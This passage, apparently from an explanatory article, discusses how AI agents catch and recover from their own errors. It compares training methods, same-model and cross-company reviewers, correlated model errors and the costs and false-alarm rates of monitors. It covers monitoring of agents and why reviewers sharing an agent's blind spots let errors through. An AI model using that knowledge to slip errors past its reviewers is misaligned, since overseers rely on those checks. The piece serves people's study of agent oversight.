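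In one run, an agent had to set a budget limit of 20,000 Chinese yuan in a system that uses dollars. It requested the exchange rate and set the limit to 20,000 in the same step. The system accepted the limit, but the agent noticed that it had used the yuan figure and changed the limit to $2,857.14.

Training raised Qwen3-8B's overall score on the two tests from 39.6 to 45.4. Reinforce++, an ordinary reinforcement-learning method, raised it to 41.3, and a better way of assigning credit to individual actions raised it to 43.2. Practising recovery added only the last two points or so. After the full training, the model corrected 2.5 percentage points more of its wrong steps than it did after Reinforce++, which had left the rate almost unchanged. It still failed to correct roughly four in five wrong steps. The model also made fewer errors in the first place, which probably explains more of the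 higher score than the extra corrections do.

### A reviewer built from the same model

MAP used GPT-4 for both its Actor and its Monitor, and one of the deep-search agents used Qwen3-30B for both searching and reviewing. Both arrangements worked. The Qwen agent gained 7.6 points from the ordinary critic, more than either of the other agents. A reviewer built from the agent's own model can evidently help, perhaps because the reviewer's prompt raises a question that doesn't come up in the agent's own reasoning. The word "Wait" had a similar effect in Tsui's experiment.

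Other results are less encouraging. Li and Cai also tested CRITIC, an existing method in which a model uses tools to criticise its own output. With CRITIC, Qwen3-8B's overall score fell from 39.6 to 38.6, while the smaller Qwen3-4B's rose from 33.2 to 34.3. They also cite ReflecTool-Bench, a test in which models were worse at detecting and recovering from their own errors than at recognising errors from elsewhere. When an agent's own model reviews its work, the reviewer is also likely to share the agent's false beliefs.

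Using a different company's model to check an agent's work helps only to a degree. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree 33% of the time. Errors were more alike among models from the same company or with the same architecture, but large, accurate models made similar errors even when they shared neither. Shashwat Goel and colleagues found in the same year that models acting as judges favour models whose errors resemble their own.

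Suppose an agent answers 100 questions wrong, and a reviewer model from another company would get 50 of them wrong on its own. At the rate Kim and colleagues found, the reviewer would give the same wrong answer as the agent on 30 of those 50, and would presumably approve them. If it picked at random among three wrong answers each time, it would approve about 17. A copy of the agent's model could approve nearly all 100 if it answered each question the same way again. Most of an agent's steps are unlike exam questions, so these figures don't estimate how many errors a reviewer would miss in practice, but they illustrate why two models' misses are likely to correlate. That correlation weakens a second check, as it does with two people.

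Giving the reviewer different evidence may help more than changing the model. In the run where GPT-5 built a website in the wrong folder, a reviewer model from another company could have believed the agent's account of its work. Even a copy of GPT-5 would probably have found the error if told to print the current folder's name and compare it with the task. Hospitals call the first kind of check a primed double-check and the second an independent one.

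### What checking costs

Extra computation is the easiest drawback of these checks to measure. The fast and slow monitors made the searches take 3% to 7% longer, compared with 12% to 22% for a critic at every step, though these figures leave out the work of preparing the lessons. In HelpMeOut, each configuration made 1,201 judgments, and all 13 together cost $107, or less than a cent per judgment. GPT-5.5 cost 65% more at medium reasoning effort than at low effort and did no better. MAP was so expensive that Mondal and colleagues ran it only once on the four-disk Tower of Hanoi.

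False alarms may be a bigger problem than the added computation. Half the episodes in HelpMeOut contained errors. If only 10 tasks in 100 did, then at the rates in the table Claude Sonnet 4.6 would raise an alarm on about 7 of those 10 and on 27 of the 90 correct tasks, so only one alarm in five would concern a task with an error. For the human annotators, the share would be more than one in three.

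An alarm can also make things worse if the agent abandons a sound approach because of it. Let $p$ be the chance that a flagged run would fail if left alone, $s$ the chance that an interruption saves a failing run, and $d$ the chance that it ruins a run that would have succeeded. Interruptions raise the overall success rate only if

$$p\,s > (1 - p)\,d$$

If $p$ is 0.2 and $s$ is 0.5, interruptions cause more failures than they prevent once they ruin more than one in eight of the runs that would have succeeded.

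Errors that an agent would have fixed itself reduce $p$, so a predictor like ReCoF could be valuable. About 70% of its warnings on desktop tasks were right. If an unresolved error always led to a failed run, $p$ would be 0.7. With $s$ still at 0.5, interruptions would then help even if they ruined every run that would have succeeded, because they would rescue 35% of the interrupted runs and ruin 30%.

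It isn't clear how often interruptions ruin good runs. In the deep-search experiments, running the critic at every step lowered 4 of the 12 scores (three agents on four tests), but only by about a point each, which could be chance. The fast and slow monitors raised all 12 scores, even though human raters judged only 73% to 80% of their suggestions reasonable, so the agents could apparently tolerate a fair amount of bad advice.

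It makes sense to accept more false alarms before an action that can't be undone, such as a payment, than before a web search. The agent that set its budget in the wrong currency could correct the limit one step later, but it could not have taken back a payment so easily. A false alarm before a payment may cause only a short delay. The designer still has to limit confirmations, because a user who has approved forty harmless actions may approve the next one without reading it, as pilots sometimes gave the right checklist response without looking at the switch.
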